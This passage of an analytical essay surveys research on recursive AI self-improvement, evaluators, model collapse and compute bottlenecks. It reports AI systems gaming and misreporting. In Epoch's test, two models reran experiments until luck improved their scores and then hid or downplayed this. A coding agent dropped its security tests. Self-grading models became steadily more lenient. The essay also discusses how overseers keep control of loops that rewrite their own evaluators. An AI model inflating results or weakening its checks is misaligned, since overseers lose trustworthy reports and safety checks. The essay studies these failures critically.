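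Real training works from a finite sample, which adds a second problem. In the simplest model, each generation consists of the frequencies in N random draws from the previous one. Diversity, meaning the chance that two random draws differ, is then multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N each generation. With 1,000 draws per generation, about 37% of the original diversity remains after 1,000 generations. An outcome that drops out never returns. Zenil presents this as a narrow result about repeated sampling, and it does not describe how neural networks behave in general.

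Later research found that collapse depends on how people assemble the training data. In the experiments in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), models avoided collapse when synthetic data accumulated alongside the real data instead of replacing it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. A model in such a network collapses if it learns, directly or through other models, from a model without stable sources of data. In the paper's example, one model trains only on synthetic data but does not collapse, because the model that supplies the data has stable sources.

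Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. *Position* (2025) examined 28 prominent papers on the subject and found at least eight definitions, some of them conflicting. Losing rare examples is a different problem from an error that grows without limit, and a training method might prevent only one of them.

### How little outside evidence is enough

Zenil's own position has changed on this point. The January 2026 version of the paper argued that models inevitably degenerate as the share of authentic data in their training approaches zero. The revised version replaces that claim with a more exact one. It models each generation as a mixture,

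Qₜ₊₁ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ

where P is the true distribution, Qₜ is the current model, and αₜ is the outside share in round t. Each round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − αₜ, so the result depends on the outside influence of all the rounds together.

Suppose αₜ = 1/(t + 2). The outside share falls towards zero, but after t rounds the error is only 1/(t + 1) of its starting value. After 99 rounds, both the outside share and the remaining error are about 1%. If instead αₜ = 1/(t + 2)², the outside share falls too quickly, and about half of the original error never goes away. The error disappears only if the outside shares add up to infinity, as they do in the first schedule but not the second. Sampling noise makes this requirement stricter. Zenil shows that the model still converges on the truth if the samples also grow faster than the outside share shrinks.

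*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) reaches a compatible result for maximum likelihood, a standard way of fitting statistical models, when data accumulates over time. Under standard assumptions, the share of real data can approach zero without collapse, and the number of samples needs to grow only slowly with the number of rounds. The paper also constructs cases that break these assumptions, where collapse can happen arbitrarily fast. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), however, describes one analysis in which avoiding collapse requires a non-negligible portion of real data, and another in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed.

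All of these results count training data, but a self-improvement loop mainly needs judgements about its changes. A proof checker can reject thousands of invalid proofs without adding a line to the training set, so its share of the data does not measure its influence. Nobody has measured the smallest amount of outside evidence that a working self-improvement loop needs to keep improving. Guo and colleagues test a small hidden audit, but they say explicitly that their limit does not prove the audit is minimal. It is unclear whether a loop would need more outside evidence as the system became more capable.

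### A standard inside a closed system

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, argues that a closed system, one that takes in no information from the world, can in principle keep improving. An observer outside the system judges the agent's performance, but the agent never receives that judgment and learns instead from an internal substitute, such as a reward function or a critic.

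Such a system has to meet conditions on feedback, coverage and scale. The internal feedback must be informative and stay aligned with what the observer wants. The agent's experience must stay broad, because even a perfect critic cannot reward good behaviour that the agent never tries. The system also needs enough memory and computing power, though Schaul treats this as a constraint that may ease with time.

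Feedback is the hardest of these to secure. Reinforcement learning can correct an agent's behaviour when the feedback is right, but it cannot correct the feedback itself, so any flaw in the critic remains for the agent to exploit. Schaul judged that no method then in use for training language models gave good enough feedback for a closed loop. Human preferences are aligned but come from outside the system, while a reward model that stores those preferences can be exploited.

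As an example, Schaul imagines a closed mathematics system built around Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The agent earns a point for each new theorem it proves and accumulates useful lemmas until it proves the Riemann hypothesis. Schaul acknowledges that this example avoids most of the difficulty with feedback, because a computer can verify a proof.

Zenil would not call Schaul's mathematics system closed, since Lean checks proofs independently of the model. The same goes for a chess program that learns by playing itself, because the rules determine who wins even though the program generates all of its own games. Zenil and Schaul therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both require a standard that the system's own output cannot change. Where that standard is located matters little, so a proof checker on the agent's own computer can serve if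 the agent cannot alter it. A loop can have such a standard for competence and still become less safe, as with the coding agent that dropped its security tests and kept 950 others.

Outside mathematics, Schaul proposes using many "language games", which are text-based interactions such as debate or negotiation, each with its own scoring rule. It is easier to write a reliable rule for one narrow game than for everything. A further critic would then decide which games were worth playing, and could wait to see their effects first. Schaul concedes that if the agent also invents and chooses its games, the overall process no longer has well-defined feedback. Schaul expects that, in practice, people who build superhuman AI will keep checking it from outside.

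### A fixed standard also sets a ceiling

An outside standard can prevent collapse but still lead a system to the wrong result. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly retrained models on their own output, using an outside verifier to remove poor examples first. One image model began with only 500 pictures of handwritten digits. After 40 rounds, it produced clear digits with the verifier and badly degraded ones without it.

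Yi and colleagues explain this with a linear regression, in which the model estimates unknown numbers from noisy data. Filtering reduces the random error but can introduce the verifier's bias. Over many rounds, the model's estimate converges on the verifier's central estimate, whether or not that is correct. The early gains therefore level off or reverse unless the verifier is unbiased. A stricter verifier changes how fast the estimate converges but not the value it converges on.

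Lu demonstrates another kind of ceiling with small logic programs instead of neural networks. A repair procedure changes the operators in a program until its output matches a target. In the larger version of the task, blind search needed 1,094 verifier calls on average to succeed, while a search that learned from counterexamples needed about 10. Both methods could reach the same 2,187 targets. Tighter limits on which operators the procedure could edit left only 81 targets reachable, however good the search was. A loop can get much faster at finding acceptable answers without being able to solve any more problems.

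Such a ceiling may be acceptable for chess or a single benchmark. Zenil points out that an intelligence explosion would require competence to spread into new areas, where no one has written tests yet. For example, a system investigating an unfamiliar physical process may have to decide what to measure and which instruments to build before anyone can tell whether its theories are improving. An evaluator that people had fixed at the start would soon be inadequate.

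## The view that evaluators can improve with the system if they stay anchored

A fixed test can stop distinguishing between candidates even on familiar tasks. If two versions of an agent both solve all 50 tasks in a test suite, the loop can't use their scores to choose between them. In a July 2026 blog post, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues report that once their agents were strong enough, the fixed evaluator rated every candidate about equally, and the search stalled.

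Some researchers let the evaluator improve along with the agent, but check each new evaluator against an anchor, such as a fixed set of human-graded examples. On this view, a system can change its evaluator and people can still correct it. The argument that changing the evaluator is the critical step depends on the altered evaluator scoring every later change, including later changes to the evaluator. With an anchor, that is no longer the case, because the loop uses outside evidence to determine which evaluators to accept.

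### Models that grade their own answers

Earlier experiments let a model's judgement change with much less outside evidence. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model both to write and to grade answers. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 sample gradings that agreed with human rankings. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each answer three times on a five-point scale. Training then made the answer with the highest average score more likely and the one with the lowest less likely. The retrained model graded the answers in the next round.

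Over two rounds of self-training, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, and its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. However, most of its skill as a judge came from people. Its agreement with human rankings was 65.1% before it saw the sample gradings, which added 13.6 points, while self-training added 3. The model's answers also more than doubled in average length, which may explain part of the higher win rate, because model judges tend to favour long answers. Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off in realistic settings.

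*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes an attempt to train the judge directly. The same model also acts as a meta-judge, comparing two of its own gradings of one answer and picking the more accurate. Training then favours the grading it picked. Over four rounds, the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, corrected for answer length, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Self-rewarding without a meta-judge reached 35.5%.

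But the judge became steadily more generous. When two gradings gave different scores, the meta-judge chose the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. After two rounds of training on these choices, the judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. With so many scores near the maximum, it was harder to tell good answers from better ones. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain did not last. The researchers stopped training the model to judge after the first two rounds and trained only its answering in the last two. The meta-judge could not correct the drift because it was the same model and shared the bias.

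*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge its reasoning step by step, because earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly on mathematics. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses a simpler reward, the log-probability the model assigns to its own answer. Training on this reward makes the model's most probable answers even more probable, which helps only if those answers tend to be right. Chen and colleagues report that researchers now apply self-improvement loops to rubrics, verifiers and meta-judges, but leave open whether this makes evaluators more stable or compounds their biases.

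### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its evaluator

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets evaluators change only when outside evidence supports the change. It is named after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep adapting because their competitors do too. It builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, and its search likewise favours agents with productive descendants.

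Each version of the system is a workspace of code containing a task agent, an evaluator that judges the task agent's work, and a meta-agent that edits the whole workspace, including its own code. For example, the task agent might write scientific papers and the evaluator might review them.

1. The system freezes one evaluator for an epoch, which is a stretch of the search. That evaluator judges all the agents until the epoch ends, so they compete under the same standard.
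2. Meanwhile, the meta-agent's edits also produce new evaluators, the challengers. The system tests them on the anchor.
3. At a checkpoint, a challenger replaces the frozen evaluator only if a cautious estimate of its accuracy on the anchor is higher. In a tie, the old evaluator stays.
4. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. It keeps scores that did not, such as the results of running a test suite.
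5. The next epoch begins, and each gap between checkpoints is twice as long as the one before.

For paper reviewers, the anchor consists of 100 papers with known decisions, half of them accepted. For proof graders, it is 100 proofs with human grades. For code reviewers on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks, it is 114 patches known to pass or fail the benchmark's tests. The meta-agent never sees the results on these examples and has to learn from a separate training set. The final scores come from a third set that the search never uses.

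The cautious estimate protects against lucky challengers. If an evaluator has judged S examples correctly and F incorrectly, its estimate is the 5th percentile of Beta(1 + S, 1 + F), the distribution of its plausible accuracy given that record. A challenger with 8 correct out of 10 gets about 0.53. An incumbent with 75 out of 100 gets about 0.67 and keeps its place, even though its raw accuracy is lower.

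Old scores must be erased when an evaluator is replaced, because scores from different evaluators are not comparable. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores in a control run, the ranking of agents barely changed after the replacement, with a correlation of at least 0.90 between the old and new rankings, so the new evaluator had little influence on the search. When they erased the scores, the ranking changed permanently, though the strongest line of agents survived.

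Erasure also adds work when an evaluator is replaced, because the new one may have to judge old work again. The widening gaps between checkpoints limit this repetition. In a search with 12,288 evaluations, the doubling schedule requires at most 24,576 repeat judgements, while a checkpoint after every evaluation could require about 75 million. The schedule also gives later evaluators, which should be better, more time to guide the search.

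People can read many of the changes that the search makes to its evaluators. The first version of the paper reviewer had a short instruction to read the paper carefully and decide whether to accept it. A later version accepted a paper only if it had a clear contribution, sound methods and enough evidence, and its instructions included the line "Do not be swayed by fluent writing alone."

### What the replacement rule guarantees

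Let Q(e) be the accuracy of evaluator e on the whole anchor. The system usually has only an estimate of Q(e), because it has not tested every candidate on every example. Suppose that each estimate is within η of the true value, and that the system chooses the candidate with the highest estimate. Iacob and colleagues prove that

Q(e_new) ≥ max Q(e) − 2η ≥ Q(e_old) − 2η

where the maximum is over all the candidates, including the old evaluator.

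Suppose that η is 3 percentage points and the best candidate is 80% accurate. The system might estimate that candidate's accuracy at only 77% and choose a rival with a slightly higher estimate, whose true accuracy could be as low as 74%. The loss can be twice η because the system may underestimate the best candidate and overestimate the chosen one. Since the old evaluator is also a candidate, the new one cannot be more than 2η worse than the old one. These losses do not add up over many replacements as long as earlier evaluators remain candidates, because the 2η limit is always measured from the best candidate.

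If the system tests every candidate on the whole anchor, η is zero and every replacement raises accuracy. With 100 equally weighted examples, each replacement must get at least one more right, so there can be at most 100 replacements. A fixed anchor therefore limits how many times the evaluator can improve. The guarantee also doesn't cover work that the anchor's examples don't represent.

### Results against a fixed evaluator

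Iacob and colleagues compared their system with a baseline that combines Hyperagents with the Huxley-Gödel search and keeps its evaluators frozen. The table shows the best agent each search found, with an outside reference where one exists.

| Task and measure | Red Queen | Fixed evaluator | Outside reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, share of 28 held-out tasks solved | 82.1% | 75.0% | 68.8% (GPT-6 Astra without either search) |
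| Polyglot, share of 166 held-out tasks solved | 71.7% | 69.9% | None |
| Scientific papers, average acceptance by four automated reviewers | 40.5% | 21.8% | None |
| Olympiad proofs, mean grade out of 7 | 4.33 | 3.73 | 4.07 (hand-built prover) |
| Olympiad proofs, share with full marks | 48.3% | 45.0% | 55.0% (hand-built prover) |

The margins in coding are small. The DeepSWE percentages correspond to 23 and 21 tasks, and the Polyglot percentages to 119 and 116. On Polyglot, the Red Queen search also used 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens, which makes that result somewhat stronger. On DeepSWE, the two searches found equally good coders with the same number of tokens, but the baseline then stopped improving, even though its full run used about 2.5 billion tokens. The Red Queen search found its winning coder after 587 million. That coder kept its lead when the coders had more time to reason,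 solving 85.7% of the tasks at medium effort, compared with 78.6% for the baseline coder.

Better code reviews probably did not produce the DeepSWE gain. Iacob and colleagues compared each reviewer's verdicts with the test results of the patches it had judged. Every reviewer before the last one accepted nearly every patch, whether it worked or not, and so gave the search "almost no signal". The winning coder appeared after three replacements, well before the useful reviewer took over. More likely, work on the reviewer also helped the coder. Of the accepted patches that changed code, 83% changed both roles or parts that both used.

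The last reviewer was much stricter. On 337 patches that it and an earlier reviewer had both judged, it accepted 19% of the failing patches, while its predecessors had accepted 85%. But it also accepted only 47% of the working patches, down from 89%. A better score on the anchor did bring better judgement of new work, despite the extra rejections of working patches.

Replacing the evaluator matters more for papers, since no test suite can score them. In a separate experiment with a cheaper model, a fixed reviewer eventually accepted all 75 of a writer's validation papers, so it could no longer guide the search. Replacing the reviewer avoided this. In the main experiment, the Red Queen writer averaged a 38.8% acceptance rate at about the same search cost as the baseline, and 40.5% after a search about five times as long.

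One of the four reviewers on that panel came from the Red Queen search and might have favoured the search's own writer. Without that reviewer, the Red Queen writer still averages 43.7%, against 25.7% for the baseline. But the judges were all AI systems and no human expert assessed the papers, so the results do not show that the science improved.

The proof results are mixed. At the point closest to the baseline's search cost, the Red Queen prover had the same mean grade as the baseline, 3.73. Only a longer search produced the prover that scored 4.33. That prover wrote more proofs that were nearly complete than the hand-built prover did, but fewer that were perfect. Its lead over the hand-built prover in mean grade also depends on the grader that evolved alongside it. The two other graders gave it 4.03 on average, compared with 4.08 for the hand-built prover and 3.60 for the baseline. The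 differences are uncertain because the test had 20 problems.

### Correcting leniency towards AI-written papers

The baseline's paper reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. A writer can exploit such a reviewer without producing better papers.

Iacob and colleagues used the reviewer's own mistakes to train its successors. Whenever the system replaced a reviewer, it collected the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted. It then scored later reviewers partly on whether they rejected those papers, using the formula

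p₊/2 + p₋/4 + r/4

where p₊ is the share of good anchor papers that the reviewer accepts, p₋ is the share of bad anchor papers that it rejects, and r is the share of the collected AI-written papers that it rejects. A reviewer that rejects everything scores 0.5, and so does one that accepts everything. To do better, a reviewer has to tell papers apart.

The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of the human papers in the held-out test and between 29% and 31% of the papers from the Red Queen writers. But its accuracy on the human papers was only 80%, compared with 84% for the best earlier reviewer in the same search and 88% for the baseline's reviewer. Half of the human papers had been good enough for acceptance, so the new reviewer was too strict with them as well.

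Equal acceptance rates are the right goal only if the two groups of papers are equally good, which nobody measured. The formula counts every collected AI-written paper as one to reject, including any that deserved acceptance. That may be a sensible correction for a reviewer known to be too lenient, but the researchers chose it rather than deriving it from the anchor.

### A loop that stopped trusting its development score

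*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an autonomous training system that learned to discount its own development metric during a public competition on reasoning puzzles. The system kept its evaluator but changed how it used the score. In each round, eight AI workers started from the same training code. One ran it unchanged, and the others tried different changes to the data or the training method. Another agent compared their scores on an internal development test with the competition's public leaderboard, and a further agent then wrote the search policy for the next round.

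| Round | Development score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

For two rounds, the development and leaderboard scores rose together. In the third, the workers found ways to improve the model's weakest area, puzzles involving equations. The development score for those puzzles rose from about 0.65 to as high as 0.82, but the leaderboard score hardly changed. The system then gave the equation puzzles less weight in training. Their development score fell, and the leaderboard score again hardly changed. Performance on these puzzles was evidently not what was limiting the leaderboard score.

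In the fourth round, the search policy was to look for changes that might lower the development score but raise the leaderboard score, such as a better balance between puzzle types. The model finished at 0.86, one point behind the best human entry, and ranked eighth out of about 4,000.

Shi and colleagues describe this as a discovery about the measurement. The eight-point gap in the third round is good evidence that the development score had become misleading. But the one-point gain afterwards is weak evidence that the new policy worked, because the researchers ran the campaign only once and report that random variation had already made small gains hard to trust.

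People had also prepared the system to make this discovery. It worked under fixed rules that it could not edit. Under those rules, the leaderboard was authoritative and the gap between the two scores was to be treated as a warning. The evaluation code was also frozen. Judged by the development score alone, the third round would have looked like the best of the campaign.

### Is an anchored loop only as good as its anchor?

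Iacob and colleagues describe their system as bringing the evaluation criterion inside the loop, but a critic can answer that the most important criterion stayed outside. The meta-agent could rewrite the evaluators, the prompts, the tools and its own procedure, but not the scoring code or the anchor. By Chen and colleagues' definition, a loop with a fixed outside anchor is still bounded. The experiments therefore do not show whether a system can safely take over its evaluation completely.

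This design has an advantage for people worried about losing control, because every proposed evaluator must be tested on examples that the system did not choose and cannot change. If a bad evaluator gets through, people can still test it and its predecessor on the same examples.

The objection is more serious as a claim about how far such a system can improve. In the University of Cambridge's announcement of the work, *The Red Queen hypothesis*, first author Alex Iacob says that an agent of this kind cannot outgrow the test used to score it. The same reasoning applies to an evaluator and its anchor, as Iacob and colleagues accept in their paper. They write that a weak or biased anchor lets evaluators drift, while a good one keeps them accurate but limits them to distinctions the anchor already makes.

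The ceiling applies to the evaluator first, and the agent can still go somewhat beyond the examples in the anchor. A grader that reliably recognises a complete proof can guide a prover towards proofs that nobody has written. Progress stops when the grader can no longer tell the remaining candidates apart.

Blind spots are a more immediate problem. People wrote all the labelled papers in the anchor, and the baseline reviewer that scored highest on such papers, at 88%, was the one that favoured AI-written work. Its accuracy on human-written papers did not reveal this bias. Similarly, if no example in a code reviewer's anchor tested how programs handle hostile input, the reviewer could stop checking for that without lowering its score. It would still satisfy the replacement inequality while approving insecure code.

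In their blog post, Iacob and colleagues reply that designers should stop using the anchor as a target. They would add richer objectives on top of it and keep it only to prevent the evaluator from drifting too far. Their first small example is the stricter paper reviewer, which learned to treat human and AI-written papers alike even though the anchor contained none written by AI. They consider it an open question how far this approach can go.

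The example supports the reply, but people did the crucial part when they noticed that reviewers were too lenient and wrote an objective to correct it. If the system had to find such problems and write the objectives itself, something would have to judge whether its new objectives were good. The anchor could not do that in the cases that matter most, where the new objective concerns something the anchor does not measure.

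People could also enlarge the anchor as the system improves, for instance by having experts assess a sample of AI-written papers. That would remove a known blind spot but require more human work. Expert grading would also become harder once the system's work was too advanced for experts to judge reliably.

### Evaluators without labelled examples

An evaluator may be able to stay anchored without labels. In *Verify by Doing*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) let an agent and its evaluator improve together without benchmark scores or reference answers. Their evaluator uses tools to inspect what the agent actually did. If the task was to complete a budget, for example, it reads the figures in the spreadsheet rather than only checking for the right headings. A fixed reviewer then compares the old and new evaluators' reports on the same work twice, reversing their order the second time. The new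 evaluator takes over only if the reviewer prefers it both times.

On AutomationBench, a set of 600 office tasks, this method solved 37.0%. The underlying model solved 22.3% in a single attempt, and a version of the Red Queen method without its labelled anchor solved 33.7%. When Lin and colleagues kept the evaluator's instructions fixed but still let it inspect the work, the method solved 35.4%, so changing those instructions added only 1.6 points. A search that could see the real benchmark scores reached 42.6%, which suggests that direct observation replaced only part of what labels provide.

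This loop also relied on things the system could not change, including the task requirements, the reviewer's instructions and the rules for accepting a new evaluator. Inspection helps only if the evaluator interprets what it inspects correctly. In one finance task, it mistook a file's timestamp for a business date and chose an output that failed. Lin and colleagues warn that the agent, the evaluator and the reviewer may share such errors. Their experiments ran for three rounds per task and started fresh with each new task, so a shared error had little time to build up.

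## The view that the critical step lies elsewhere

A system with an excellent evaluator could still improve slowly if it lacked the chips to test its ideas. Some researchers therefore think computing power matters more than who controls the evaluator, and others think the ability to do original research matters more. A third group thinks a capable system becomes dangerous before it edits any evaluator.

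These views often concern different questions because "critical" has two meanings. A step is critical for speed if improvement can't accelerate much without it. It is critical for safety if, once a system has taken it, people can no longer prevent or repair serious harm. The argument that editing the evaluator is the critical step concerns safety, while most work on computing power concerns speed. Evidence that chips limit progress doesn't refute the safety argument, since a system could improve by 2% a year and still pass on every error in an evaluator it had rewritten.

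### Computing power for experiments

Testing a new training method usually requires training a model with it. If the number of AI researchers rose a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same, the researchers might choose experiments so well that they needed to run fewer, or they might just wait for the same chips.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution. Here it is the percentage by which companies raise compute per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If it is above 1, labour and compute can largely replace each other. If it is below 1, each is of little use without the other. With K for research compute, L for research labour and equal weight on both, total research effort F is

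- (√K + √L)² / 4 if the elasticity is 2
- 2KL / (K + L) if the elasticity is 0.5

With one unit of each input, F is 1. Multiplying the labour by 1,000 then raises effort 266-fold in the first case. In the second case effort doesn't quite double, and no amount of extra labour would raise it above 2.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this effort into an equation for the quality of algorithms, A:

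dA/dt = θ A^φ F^λ

Here θ sets the scale, φ describes how past improvements affect the next ones, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel. Once AI can replace human researchers, better algorithms let the same chips run more of them, so L grows with A. If the elasticity is above 1, progress explodes when φ + λ is greater than 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion requires φ alone to exceed 1. With φ that high, a fixed staff of human researchers would already be enough for an explosion, which they find implausible.

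Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. With their first model, they attributed this to substitution and got an elasticity of 2.58.

The second model counts experiments close in size to the largest current models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each unit of compute became cheaper. The companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, which suggests that they couldn't do without the experiments. This model gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking adds nothing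 without extra experiments.

The data are too weak to choose between the two models. Whitfill and Wu had only one reported ratio of research compute to training compute, 1 to 3 at OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. That ratio determines the number of large experiments in the second model, so they are assuming that the number is constant, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. The first model has better data but ignores the growing size of AI models. Adding training compute to the regression changed the estimate, which should not have happened if the first model were correct.

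### Faster progress at Anthropic

More recent evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees.

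Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main estimate, based on an index of benchmark scores, was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

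METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

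In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes that compute was not a strong bottleneck on progress, though it could still become the limit later. On this reading, progress roughly doubled when research labour grew faster, even though compute kept growing at its old rate. Under a strong bottleneck, the extra labour would have made little difference.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments too. One model that Tadepalli uses makes software progress proportional to

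labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Doubling progress then takes about 3.5 times the labour if compute stays constant, but only twice the labour if compute also doubles. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for the added compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. If so, Davidson's inference is weaker, because the extra labour didn't produce the doubling by itself.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling to estimate how much faster the researchers must be working. The estimate is perhaps ten times, because labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are only one input to better models. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, notes that Anthropic staff informally report about twelve times. These reports give some independent support, though people judge their own productivity poorly,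 and Anthropic says that an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer almost certainly overstates the true gain. Cotra's calculation assumes that compute and labour matter about equally, so it can't be evidence that compute is a constraint.

### Research ability and the choice of questions

Getting faster at well-specified tasks may not make a system a good researcher. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

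*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI used SDPO as the standard for comparison. In this method, which humans recently invented, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen SDPO.

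On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training, and at equal training time it achieved 15%. Most of the method seems to have come from earlier work. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models reported their results as successes after rerunning almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves, which reduced the value of having an AI do the research.

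Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but they still fell short of SDPO. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a method based on a partial copy of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Part of the difficulty was therefore implementing a known idea. The test used a single invention, and Owen and Bye expect its results to become outdated quickly, since recent models do far better than those of a year earlier.

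*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes a related distinction between open-ended research and tasks where success is easy to verify, on which agents are making progress. Salvaggio describes a summer 2026 experiment in open-ended research, in which agents received research questions from unpublished papers and the papers' authors graded their answers. The agents handled the engineering but did not respond to feedback or change course when an approach had clearly failed.

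A human researcher in that position would ask whether the question was still worth pursuing. Chen and colleagues call this skill direction-setting and divide it into choosing what deserves evaluation and then verifying whether an answer is right. Better checkers help with verification, but not necessarily with choosing what to evaluate.

### Evaluation as one factor among several

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines several of these factors in one model. It treats the self-improving system as the whole research operation, including its people, computers and evaluation procedures. The main quantity resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic:

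R = χa / σ

- a is the gain, meaning how much a small improvement in AI's research ability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way.
- χ is the share of that gain, between 0 and 1, that survives evaluation, integration, training and deployment. Burtsev calls it operational closure.
- σ is the rate at which further progress becomes harder.

If R is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. If R is below 1, the effect fades. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, a is 3, χ starts at 0.5 and σ at 2, so R starts at 0.75. If χ alone rose to 0.8, R would be 1.2 and the process would become self-amplifying.

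Evaluation affects χ because an AI-written improvement raises later productivity only if somebody or something recognises it as an improvement and it reaches the next model. If human reviewers can't keep up with the volume of proposals, χ falls. Replacing the reviewers could raise χ, but so could giving them better tools, and Burtsev notes that χ can be high even with substantial human participation. So R can exceed 1 without the system taking over its own evaluation.

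The other factors can matter just as much. Delay, the time an improvement takes to lead to better research, limits how fast amplification can happen. With R at 1.2 and a delay of six months, a small lead grows by at most 20% per cycle, or 44% a year, however many researchers and chips are available. Rising difficulty can end the process. In the same scenario, σ has doubled to 4 by halfway to the limit of what current methods can achieve, which brings R back to about 0.75 even though almost all of the gain now survives.

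In this model, more compute speeds everything up without changing R, unless it also raises the gain or χ. Fast progress is therefore weak evidence of self-amplification, and the doubling at Anthropic could have occurred with R above or below 1.

Burtsev's numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured a, χ or σ. Raising a from 0.5 to 15 shortens the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence from about 53 years to less than six months, so the model can't predict how long that interval will be.

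The model also leaves out the danger people worry about when a system edits its own evaluator. Because χ can't fall below zero, a bad evaluator in this model can waste improvements but can't let through changes that make later systems worse. Burtsev also measures capability by the resources needed to complete a fixed set of tasks, which assumes that the system doesn't change the standard. The model can help show how evaluation affects the speed of improvement, but not what happens when the standard changes.

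### How far evaluation answers the other bottlenecks

Those who stress the evaluator's importance reply that it determines which experiments count and which results people believe. Chen and colleagues call the evaluator the one bottleneck that recurs in every kind of self-improvement they surveyed.

Better evaluation could reduce the compute that research needs, which answers part of the argument about compute. Whitfill and Wu note that if researchers could predict full-scale results from experiments a thousandth of the size, the same chips could support a thousand times as many useful experiments. Judging when a small experiment can stand in for a large one is an evaluation problem, as is recognizing a hopeless run early enough to stop it. But some methods may behave differently at full scale, and testing those would still require the large run, however good the evaluator.

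The reply is stronger on research ability. A good evaluator would have rejected the lucky reruns in Epoch's test and shown that the agents in Salvaggio's example needed to start again. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure, so evaluation may become a tighter constraint.

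Choosing questions is harder to count as evaluation. One could say that a researcher who picks a question is evaluating questions, but "evaluation" would then cover almost all scientific judgement, and the claim that it is the bottleneck would no longer refer to anything a designer could lock away from the system.

Even where the reply succeeds, it shows only that good evaluation is critical for speed. The system does not have to write the evaluator itself. People could write a better one, or let the system propose changes and test them against an anchor, as the Red Queen Gödel Machine does.

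Speed does, however, create pressure to hand evaluation over. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates how much research is possible with unlimited compute if some tasks still require people. With an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, the limit is

L / (1 − α)²

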